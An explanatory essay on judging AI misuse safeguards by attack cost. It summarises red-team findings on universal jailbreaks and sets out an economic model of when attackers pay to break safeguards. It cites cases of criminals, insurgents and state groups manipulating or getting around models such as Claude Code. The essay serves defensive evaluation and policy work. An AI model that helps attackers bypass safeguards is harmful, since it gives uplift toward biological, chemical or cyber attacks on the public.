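# How much attack cost is enough to deter catastrophic misuse of AI models

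## What attack cost means and why it is used to judge safeguards

Attack cost is the money, computing power, time and skill an attacker needs, and the risk of arrest they must accept, to get dangerous help from an AI model that its developer has tried to protect. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to models that can answer expert questions about pathogens, toxic chemicals and software flaws. They add safeguards meant to keep such answers from people who would use them to kill or sabotage. Skilled testers usually find some way past these safeguards. It has become common to judge whether the safeguards are good enough by how much effort the testers needed and whether a real attacker could or would make the same effort.

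### Catastrophic misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind strategy paper, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Most such misuse is small, such as a forged invoice or a phishing email. Catastrophic misuse is mainly biological, chemical or digital. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, lists three cyber scenarios: a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with losses in the billions. In biology, OpenAI distinguishes a novice pursuing a known pathogen from an expert pursuing a new one.

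A model matters to such people only to the extent that it gives them uplift, meaning a higher chance of success than they would have without it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, measured one part of this uplift. Non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Turning a feasible protocol into a weapon would still take much more work. Cyberattacks leave less for the attacker to do, because the model can do much of the work itself. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

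### Safeguards and the ways past them

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers combine several. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. They also monitor accounts and restrict or ban suspicious ones. Some reserve the model's riskiest abilities for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

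On Astra, a fast classifier scans every conversation for biological, chemical or cyber content and passes what it flags to a slower reasoning model, which blocks or allows the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 handles cyber requests similarly. According to its *System Card* (2026), a probe screens the model's internal activity and passes suspicious traffic to a second classifier, and on most interfaces a weaker model then answers the flagged request.

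Tighter safeguards also tend to produce more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. When the biosecurity group SecureBio tested Astra, the model's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. They also blocked 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. A developer could tighten the safeguards further to catch more of the requests they should refuse, but this would also block more legitimate work by biologists and security engineers.

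A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get one answer but fail on the next question. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most dangerous requests in a domain. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a single toxic reply.

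Each study defines a universal jailbreak differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that ranks models by how much it costs to break them, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic defines it for cyber as a jailbreak that unblocks "most or all" tasks at once. AISI requires an attack to work across a range of malicious requests. The same model could therefore have a universal jailbreak under one definition but not under another.

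Testers care more about the universal kind because a catastrophe takes many steps. OpenAI is less worried about a single biological answer slipping past one layer, on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting to get anywhere. If every question needs its own jailbreak, the attacker pays again at each step. With a universal jailbreak the attacker pays once. (Cyber is a partial exception. OpenAI also keeps track of narrow failures there, where one of them would enable a consequential step.)

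### Why the price became the yardstick

By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, and these reliably extracted forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. A pass-or-fail test is not much use when every system fails. But the expert time AISI needed to break them ranged from minutes to hours, so evaluators could use effort to distinguish well-defended models from badly defended ones. Effort was also the part of the result that developers could improve.

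AISI's claim covers models released up to October 2025, and the evidence since then is more mixed. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which suggests the streak had not ended. In June AISI tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards and found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. AISI called those results interim and was still working on the attack when Anthropic published them.

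Then in July FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and found no universal jailbreak for two of them, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red teams (people paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses) found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, although OpenAI's own searches found new ones, which it then mitigated.

Some published tests now end without a universal jailbreak, but even these results are expressed as attack costs. FAR.AI gave a lower bound for the two strong models, concluding that finding a universal jailbreak with its methods would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model built on deep learning, so it aims to make them take considerable time and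 effort to discover. These two developers have the best results so far, and neither promises that its model cannot be broken.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are at the other end of the scale. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals trained into them, that users can switch off any added classifier, and that the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's computer.

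The cost of an attack does not by itself establish the level of risk, because whether $14,000 is reassuring or alarming depends on who is paying. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming, their own company's method, can quantify how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

### The units of cost

Testers report attack cost in whatever unit their method produces. FAR.AI uses dollars, AISI uses hours of expert time, and OpenAI has published figures in hours of computing. Anthropic refers to "effort, expertise, and attempt volume". None of these testers measures the risk of arrest, and they probably could not, because red teams, unlike criminals, have permission to attack.

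Computing time is easy to convert into dollars because anyone can rent it. OpenAI estimates that one portion of its automated red-teaming of Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, which comes to $300,000 at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. That figure covers only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attacking models. It also comes from testers who could see Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot. Because the figure measures OpenAI's own effort, an attacker's spending could be very different. Someone without the testers' access might have to spend far more, though an attacker with one good idea might spend far less.

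Expert hours are hard to convert into a cost for an attacker. Suppose a specialist who charges $200 an hour needs ten hours to find a universal jailbreak. A company commissioning a test would pay $2,000. For a lone attacker who lacks the skill, that figure is right only if the attacker can hire the specialist. The specialist may refuse, take the money and deliver nothing, or go to the police, and each extra person who knows about the plan is another chance for it to fail. The attacker may therefore decide to learn the skill instead, which would take months of work. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did to develop a similar attack, but it doesn't say how much longer, so any multiplier would be a guess.

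The cost of an attack also depends on which skills the attacker lacks, and at least two kinds matter: expertise in the subject and skill with language models. Anthropic's draft scheme for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks scores separately how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing hacking tools and how much skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. A jailbreak can score high on one scale and low on the other. Similarly, a good virologist may not know how to get past a classifier, while a skilled jailbreaker may not know which questions to ask about a virus or which of the answers are wrong.

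Skill and time can also substitute for money, so a skilled attacker with plenty of free time may need hardly any. FAR.AI estimated the dollar cost of its attacks for a low-effort attacker using its toolkit, and found that for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by ten. It warns that these figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

For these reasons, a single dollar figure for attack cost is a simplification, though often a useful one. It works best for attackers who can buy what they lack without much danger, such as a state or an established criminal group, and worst for a frightened amateur working alone.

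### From success rates to cost

Many studies report no cost at all. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which an attack gets the forbidden help. A simple identity connects the two:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If an attempt costs $0.10 and 1% of attempts succeed, each success costs $10 on average, because a thousand attempts cost $100 and yield about ten successes. Halving the success rate or doubling the cost of an attempt would double the cost per success, so a developer can work on either.

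The $10 is an average, so an attacker may succeed for less or need to spend more. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, an attacker who spends $10 on 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through, and one who spends $30 on 300 attempts has a 95% chance. A 99% refusal rate therefore gives almost no protection against someone who can try 300 times. OpenAI scores some of its own tests in a similar way, passing the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts.

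The choice of denominator can distort an estimate of attack cost. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models (2026)*, a red-team study of two Anthropic models, tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. A study with this design can report the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests that succeed at least once, and the two can differ enormously. Suppose an attacker tries each of 100 requests 100 times, at ten cents a try, and succeeds 100 times in all. If each request succeeds exactly once, the success rate is 1% by attempt and 100% by request, and the attacker can get any answer for about $10. If all 100 successes fall on one request, the rate by attempt is still 1%, but that answer costs ten cents and spending $10 on any of the other 99 gets nothing.

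Attack cost also depends on exactly what the testers attacked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which means attack success rates of 8.5% and 41%. On the high-risk biological prompts in the same battery, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%, yet it is one of the two models for which FAR.AI could find no universal jailbreak. These results are compatible because OpenAI had attacking models write the biological prompts specifically to beat its earlier models, and ran them with the classifiers switched off. The 5.8% therefore describes one layer of the defence against the attacks most likely to defeat it. Putting that number into the identity would give a cost of roughly one attempt per success, which would be badly wrong for the product that customers use.

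The identity also covers only the running cost. An attacker usually has to find a working jailbreak first, which is a separate, one-off expense. Suppose the search costs $2,000, after which each attempt costs $0.10 and half of them succeed. Two hundred useful answers then cost another $40. Nearly all the money is spent on the search, which is why studies of universal jailbreaks estimate the cost of finding one and mostly ignore the cost of using it.

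### What "enough" can mean

Suppose that breaking a model's safeguards costs $5,000 in total. That is enough if the attacker cannot get $5,000, or has the money but doesn't expect the attack to be worth the expense and risk. If the attacker has an equally good way to get the same help elsewhere for less, $5,000 is enough only in the sense that raising the cost further would prevent nothing.

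## Choosing the test that the cost must pass

Breaking a model's safeguards makes sense for an attacker if the model's help is worth more than it costs, and it is possible only if the attacker can afford it. As a formula, the attacker pays if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*V* > *C* + *qF*  and  *C* ≤ *B*

Here *p*₁ is the attacker's chance of success with the model, and *p*₀ is the chance with the best alternative, such as a weaker model, a hired expert or a textbook. *V* is the value the attacker places on success, *C* is the attack cost, and *B* is the attacker's budget. Using the model adds *q* to the chance of getting caught, and *F* is what the attacker loses if caught. The left inequality is the payoff condition, and the right one is the budget condition.

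A safeguard only has to make one of these conditions fail. The attacker's willingness to pay, the most they will spend before giving up, is therefore the smaller of *B* and (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*V* − *qF*. Any attack cost above that amount deters that attacker.

### What goes into each term

The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is the uplift. If it is zero, nobody has a reason to pay for an attack, and the developer needs no safeguards. The developer can argue this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Shah and colleagues call this an "inability" safety case, in which the developer shows by testing that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm.

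Where there is real uplift, *p*₁ has to account for the chance that the attacker never finds a jailbreak. Suppose the attacker has a 5% chance of success with the alternative and a 15% chance with an unlocked model, but only a 50% chance of unlocking it. Then *p*₁ is 10%, and the uplift is five percentage points instead of ten. The attacker pays for the search whether or not it succeeds.

*V* is mostly money for a criminal, but for other attackers it may include revenge, fame or service to a cause, which outsiders can hardly measure.

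Attack cost, as defined earlier, includes the risk of arrest. The formula counts that risk separately as *qF*, so *C* here covers only money, computing, time and skill. The probability *q* is only the added risk of arrest. For an extortion gang, which already risks arrest, *q* is how much more likely arrest becomes once the gang has sent suspicious requests to a company that keeps logs. *F* includes prison, lost income and the end of the attacker's other plans.

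The formula also treats the alternative as free. If the alternative costs $10,000, an attacker who uses the model instead saves that money, so they would pay up to $10,000 more for a jailbreak.

*B* is several budgets, because an attack has to fit within the attacker's money, free time and skill separately. A wealthy person who cannot break a classifier, and is afraid to hire someone who can, fails the budget condition.

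### Two illustrative attackers

Suppose a ransomware crew expects $2 million from a successful attack on a large company. Its chance of success is 5% without the model and 15% with it. The uplift is worth 10% of $2 million, so the crew will pay up to $200,000 to use the model if it ignores the risk of arrest. If using the model adds a 1% chance of arrest, and the crew would give $5 million to avoid arrest, *qF* is 1% of $5 million, or $50,000, and the most it will pay falls to $150,000.

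The limit depends heavily on what the crew could do without the model. If other tools improve until the crew has a 12% chance of success without it, the uplift shrinks to three percentage points, which is worth $60,000, or $10,000 after accounting for the risk of arrest. A safeguard that costs $20,000 to break would now be enough, when before it fell far short. But the victim is worse off, since the crew's chance of success without the model has more than doubled. Passing the test means only that this model adds too little for the attacker to pay to break its safeguard.

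The other attacker wants to kill as many people as possible and puts no limit on *V*. The payoff condition then holds for any uplift, and a developer could raise the cost from $10,000 to $10 million without making the attack less attractive. The threat of prison doesn't deter this attacker either. Only capture before the attack or a lack of money, skill or time can stop them.

Suppose an attacker has $20,000. They cannot afford an attack cost of $25,000, but they seem able to afford $15,000. However, the plot also needs equipment and materials. If those cost $12,000, only $8,000 is left for the model, so an attack cost of $15,000 is already more than the attacker can pay. *C* should therefore be compared with the money left after paying for the rest of the plan, rather than with the attacker's total wealth.

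The crew fears arrest at any time, because a prison sentence would spoil the profit. The mass-casualty attacker cares only about being arrested before the attack, because that would stop it. Early detection therefore counts as a reduction in this attacker's chance of success, *p*₁.

"No limit" is a worst-case assumption. Taken literally, it describes someone who would give up everything for a one-in-a-billion improvement in the odds, and probably very few people are like that. It is still worth using because a developer cannot observe *V*, and guessing too low could lead to many deaths. Budgets are easier to estimate than *V*, though still hard.

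With these numbers, a cost of $25,000 would stop the would-be mass murderer but not the extortionists, who have more money. A group with a large budget and no limit on *V* would meet both conditions at any cost a developer is likely to impose.

### Costs, punishment and denial

The payoff condition adapts a model from economics. Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. (Utility is an economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome.) If π is the probability of conviction, *Y* the gain from the offence and *f* the punishment expressed in money, the expected utility is

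π*U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − π)*U*(*Y*)

For someone indifferent to risk, *U* is a straight line and the expression reduces to *Y* − π*f*, the gain minus the expected punishment. The attacker's formula has the same structure, with *V* in place of *Y* and *qF* in place of π*f*, but it also includes the chance that the attack fails, the price of the model's help and a comparison with an alternative.

Becker cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, who compared American states on seven serious crimes, including burglary and car theft. There were fewer offences where conviction was more likely and where punishment was heavier, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. In Becker's model, that larger effect suggests that real offenders on balance like risk rather than being indifferent to it.

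If the same holds for people who misuse AI, two penalties with the same *qF* can deter differently. A 1% chance of losing $5 million and a 5% chance of losing $1 million both give an expected loss of $50,000, but the 5% chance should deter more. This would help developers, who can affect the chance of detection but not prison sentences. However, comparisons between states cannot easily separate the effect of policing from other differences between them, and findings about car thieves may not apply to bioterrorists.

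Around 1960, while working on nuclear strategy, the political scientist Glenn Snyder drew a related distinction between deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to hurt an enemy who attacks, and deterrence by denial, which means convincing the enemy that the attack will fail. *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an annotated bibliography from the Australian navy, gives a later definition of denial as making an action "infeasible or unlikely to succeed".

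In Cold War Europe, denial meant ground forces able to stop a Soviet army from taking territory, and punishment meant nuclear retaliation. Yamashita uses Snyder's work to compare the two in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. Nuclear punishment would do enormous damage, but the defender might well hesitate to carry it out, and the enemy would find the damage hard to estimate. Denial would do less damage, but the defender would be much more likely to carry it out, and the enemy could estimate its effects more easily.

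A safeguard on an AI model that raises *C* or lowers *p*₁ works by denial, while the threat of prosecution works by punishment. A classifier checks every request, but police will investigate only a few users. Denial and punishment overlap in practice, and Snyder thought that no perfectly sharp line divides them. For example, a monitoring system that bans an account denies help to its owner and may also produce evidence for a prosecutor.

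*Beyond deterrence* (2023), a paper on denial strategies, identifies two advantages of denial that also apply to AI. First, a defender can demonstrate denial in advance, whereas a willingness to punish is hard to prove. A developer does something similar by publishing the results of a long, unsuccessful red-team attack. This matters because attackers act on the cost they expect, which may be far from the true cost. Second, denial remains useful after deterrence has failed, since a classifier still blocks requests from people its reputation did not discourage.

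Snyder separated deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability. By that distinction, only the payoff condition describes deterrence. Someone stopped only by the budget condition still wants to attack, and may save money, learn the missing skill or find a partner, so the protection lasts only while *C* stays above *B*.

The theory fits states better than mass murderers. In a formula by the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita reproduces, an aggressor benefits from an attack only if the defender does not retaliate. That is reasonable for an invasion that a counterattack could reverse, but someone who has released a pathogen has already achieved their aim, whatever the police do next.

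### Whether terrorists calculate

Many people doubt that this reasoning applies to terrorists, because someone who is ready to die for a cause, or who acts out of rage or delusion, does not seem to be comparing expected values. The doubt is reasonable, since experimenters have repeatedly found that ordinary people depart from expected utility theory, for instance by giving small probabilities too much weight, and there is no reason to expect better from someone planning a massacre. An attacker who overestimates how much the model will help, or underestimates how hard it is to get that help, will start attacks that the payoff condition rules out.

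Becker's partial answer was that the theory does not assume perfect knowledge or rapid calculation. To judge safeguards, it is enough that fewer people attempt an attack as the cost rises, even if no individual weighs the cost against the gain. Becker also counted "psychic" income as part of the gain, so *V* can include hatred or the hope of glory. But this makes the theory hard to refute, since a large enough *V* can explain any attack after the event. The payoff condition is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting what a particular fanatic will do.

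Some evidence suggests that politically motivated attackers respond to obstacles. Hijackings of American airliners fell sharply in 1973, the year the United States began screening all passengers for weapons. But the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, also agreed that year to return or prosecute them, so hijacking became harder and punishment more likely at the same time. Most of those hijackers also wanted transport, ransom or publicity, so the case is weaker evidence about people who want mass deaths.

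In an organised group, the people who choose and fund a plot are often not the people who die carrying it out. Leaders with limited money have to choose between plots, so they have good reason to care whether one will work, even if their recruits care little about surviving. This argument does not apply to a lone attacker, who both plans the attack and carries it out.

The objection is much weaker against the budget condition. Someone who cannot get past a classifier gets no help from the model, whether or not they have thought carefully about the attack. For ideological attackers, the safer test is whether the cost exceeds their budget, because it doesn't assume they will give up when an attack isn't worth the cost.

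Even *C* ≤ *B* is not a clear-cut test, because a lucky attacker can find a jailbreak for less than the average cost. If the search consists of many cheap, independent attempts and costs $15,000 on average, an attacker with $5,000 still has about a 28% chance of succeeding. The average cost therefore has to be well above the attacker's budget to make success unlikely.

### Small targets and cheap attacks

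The payoff condition fits profit-seeking criminals best, because *V* is money and they can compare it directly with what they spend. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of their trade:

value of an attack = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Building one costs about the same however many users the software has, although well-tested programs are harder to break. A program with 10 million users may cost more to attack than one with 10,000, but not a thousand times more. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software, and obscure programs have been fairly safe despite being badly defended.

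That protection disappears when the fixed cost falls. Suppose a criminal makes an average of 25 cents per user. The criminal needs 4,000 users to break even on a $1,000 exploit, but only 40 on a $10 exploit.

To test the idea, Carlini and colleagues gave a language model the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these reports by hand and confirmed 19 flaws, three of them severe. The run cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed flaw, not counting the researchers' time. They considered this too expensive to be profitable yet, and the model available then could not build working exploits for the flaws it found.

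Another of their experiments is close to the payoff condition because it compares a model with an alternative. They searched half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, for passwords and other secrets. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords. Language models cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, with fewer false alarms. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model was the better value if a password was worth more than 40 cents. A thief who valued passwords at less would have kept using the conventional tool, even though the model was better at the task.

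Criminals working at this scale can also tolerate mistakes. If 10% of the exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the income. An unreliable model is much less useful for a plot that fails if a single step is wrong.

The paper dates from May 2025, when models were poor at finding new flaws in popular, well-tested software, but they have since improved. *Failure got cheap*, by the blogger lucavauda, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in about 1,000 runs costing under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 each. Lucavauda argues that cheap attempts have changed the high end of the exploit market as well as the low end, and notes that one broker offers up to $7 million for a complete set of exploits against iPhones.

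This means that *V* depends partly on the model itself. If a model makes attacks cheaper, criminals will target victims who weren't worth attacking before, and the combined value of those victims adds to what a criminal will pay for a jailbreak. An estimate of *V* based on the largest single ransom could therefore be much too low.

### Breaking the safeguard and using the capability

So far *C* has been a single number, but the one-off search for a universal jailbreak and the running cost of using it behave differently. If *S* is the cost of the search, *u* the cost of each use, *n* the number of targets and *v* the value of success against one of them, the payoff condition becomes

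*n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*v* > *S* + *nu* + *qF*

Safeguards mainly raise *S*. The price of computing and the model's efficiency determine most of *u*, and a test with the safeguards switched off measures *u* alone.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest that AISI has built, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, compromised the network in all 12 runs without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

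Several of the test's conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI used a pre-release version of the model with its cyber safeguards disabled. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if they already had a foothold, though they had no login credentials. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. Unlike a real attacker, the models had no internet access. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

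The $168 covers only the use of the model. It does not measure how hard it is to get past OpenAI's safeguards, and it leaves out the work of choosing victims, avoiding detection, collecting the money and hiding it. But once someone has an unlocked model, $168 can be enough to pay for the computing in an intrusion of this kind. For an attacker with even a modest budget, nearly all the protection on the model's side therefore has to come from *S*.

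The more often an attacker can reuse a jailbreak, the less its one-off cost deters them. Suppose each use costs $168, a crew could extort $20,000 from a small firm, and the model raises the crew's chance of success by ten percentage points. Each attempt then adds $2,000 to the crew's expected income, or $1,832 after paying for the model. If we ignore the risk of arrest and the crew's other expenses, a jailbreak that costs $14,000, the lower bound FAR.AI gave for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, pays for itself after eight attempts. One that costs $200,000 takes 110. If the developer closes the jailbreak after 20 attempts, the crew would expect to lose money on any jailbreak that costs more than $36,640. If the developer never closes it and the crew never runs out of targets, a patient crew would eventually recover any upfront cost it could afford.

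## Estimating what attackers can spend and what they want

To use the budget and payoff conditions, a developer needs some idea of an attacker's money, skill, time and aims. Published safety policies are often vague about these. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, searched the policies of twelve AI developers for descriptions of possible attackers. Magic, a small developer, was unusually specific. Its policy describes someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million of computing on breaking critical infrastructure. Other companies wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining the terms, so readers can't tell whether a $14,000 jailbreak would be expensive for a "well-resourced" attacker. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker.

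Past attacks are a better guide, although they show what attackers spent, which may be far less than they had.

### Lone attackers

Most lone attackers spend very little. Zhang estimates that the woman who stabbed the British politician Stephen Timms in 2010 spent at most $75. Lone attackers who used chatbots seem fairly similar. In January 2025 an American soldier asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to the police, and then blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He was the only person who died. That May, an attacker who had written a manifesto with ChatGPT carried out a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, according to the German broadcaster DW. Both could probably have carried out their attacks without a chatbot.

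DW also quotes researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online extremism (not the Chinese AI company). They have seen extremists on Telegram swapping prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. The extremists may share accounts partly to stay anonymous, but people who split a bill of about $20 a month seem unlikely to pay thousands of dollars for a jailbreak.

But attackers who spend little may have more available. A stabbing costs $75 because knives are cheap, and someone set on killing thousands might empty a savings account or sell a car. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts something as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The $30,000 limit is well above what lone attackers have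 usually spent, but it is an assumption in a worked example, and some lone attackers will have more.

Lone attackers may have more time than money. Zhang cites a study of American terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016, which include groups as well as individuals. Only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable dates. Of those, a fifth took ten days or less to plan, but a quarter took more than nine months. Someone with nine free months can learn a good deal about jailbreaks without spending any money.

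### Small groups and insurgents

Small terrorist groups have also spent little on their attacks. Zhang uses a study by Emilie Oftedal of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 prices. The attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, cost about $900,000 in the same prices. Al-Qaeda probably had less trouble raising the money than finding nineteen men who would train for the attack, keep it secret and die in it.

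The best evidence on how an armed group uses AI comes from the researcher Antonia Juelich, who held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the two main factions of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, work on weapons, keep operations secret and review missions afterwards. ADF Magazine adds that the group had specialised AI units and internal training, and that its members got around some of the safeguards.

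So at least one insurgent group treats AI as a skill worth organising for, which makes it a more capable attacker than its individual members. But the evidence is limited to what former members remembered and were willing to tell Juelich, and it can't establish how many attacks failed or would have gone ahead anyway.

Boko Haram's use of AI was conventional. The Decoder quotes Juelich's finding that some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, and she treats this as a warning. But groups like this have reasons to hold back. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that terrorists who depend on local people for recruits, supplies and legitimacy risk losing that support if they kill indiscriminately. This restraint varies even within one movement. The faction now called Islamic State West Africa Province split from Boko Haram's leader in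 2016 partly because he was killing Muslim civilians.

### Criminal organisations

Ransomware groups run as businesses, and some are large. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that victims paid them about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. It also estimates that Conti, a Russian-speaking group, took at least $180 million in 2021. Conti's leaked messages suggest that it spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services, and Zhang likewise puts its campaigns at between $1 million and $10 million. Conti could therefore have afforded a far more expensive jailbreak than any in the published tests, if it had expected to earn the money back.

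These groups want money, and causing a catastrophe can hurt their business. In May 2021 an attack by the DarkSide group led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the eastern United States for several days. The company paid a $4.4 million ransom. DarkSide said it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society, and it disbanded within days under pressure from the authorities. A gang like this is more likely to cause a disaster by misjudging an attack than by setting out to cause one.

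Small operators can now demand large sums too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. The criminal then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and stole API keys from at least one. An API key lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

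An attacker who steals an API key may have lower running costs and a lower risk of arrest than a test with paid accounts would suggest, because the key's owner pays for the computing and the logs record the owner's account. The attacker still has to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have its strongest cyber safeguards. The safeguards may have deterred attackers, or Anthropic may have missed those who got through.

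### A wealthy sect

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented example of a rich private group that wanted to kill on a large scale. The sect had around 10,000 followers in Japan, including trained scientists, and its leader prophesied an apocalyptic war. Zhang estimates that its programme to make sarin, a nerve agent, cost about $69 million in 2026 prices. Members released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands.

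The sect also worked on biological weapons for several years and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. Its attempts to use botulinum toxin had no evident effect, and the anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a vaccine strain that is practically harmless to people. The chief biologist had studied virology, which prepared him poorly for working with bacteria. The leaders also kept the work within a small, trusted circle, so few people could notice mistakes. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) attributes the limited success of non-state groups in biology to the complexity of the work itself.

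Aum could easily have paid any attack cost mentioned so far. It might have gained more from a modern AI model than most attackers would, because it had money, facilities and commitment but lacked an expert who would point out its errors. Nobody can know whether good advice would have been enough for it to succeed, since the sect's leaders might have ignored it.

### States

The Soviet Union secretly ran the largest known biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Estimates of its staff run to about 60,000 people. Its budget was secret, but former insiders' accounts suggest a rough figure of hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. The programme produced weapons in quantity, but there is no proof that Moscow ever used them in a war. CNAS thinks states are unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy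 and imprecise.

States use cyber weapons far more readily, and they spend heavily on them. RAND, an American research institute, reports that the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and cites an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. RAND also warns against judging a state by the full price of an attack, because a state that already has the staff, tools and access pays only the marginal cost of using them again. A government with a permanent team of jailbreakers could likewise attack each new model for little extra money.

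States have already used commercial AI models in cyberattacks. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 organisations around the world. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group (Fortune, 2025). The targets included government agencies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and the attackers breached a small number of them (Qasim, 2025). Anthropic's 2026 report describes a later campaign against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments connect with Russian intelligence.

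Both groups presumably had skilled hackers already, yet they still risked discovery to use an American company's product. A developer therefore can't assume that well-resourced attackers will ignore its model because they have alternatives. The threat of arrest probably matters little to them, since their own governments are unlikely to hand them over.

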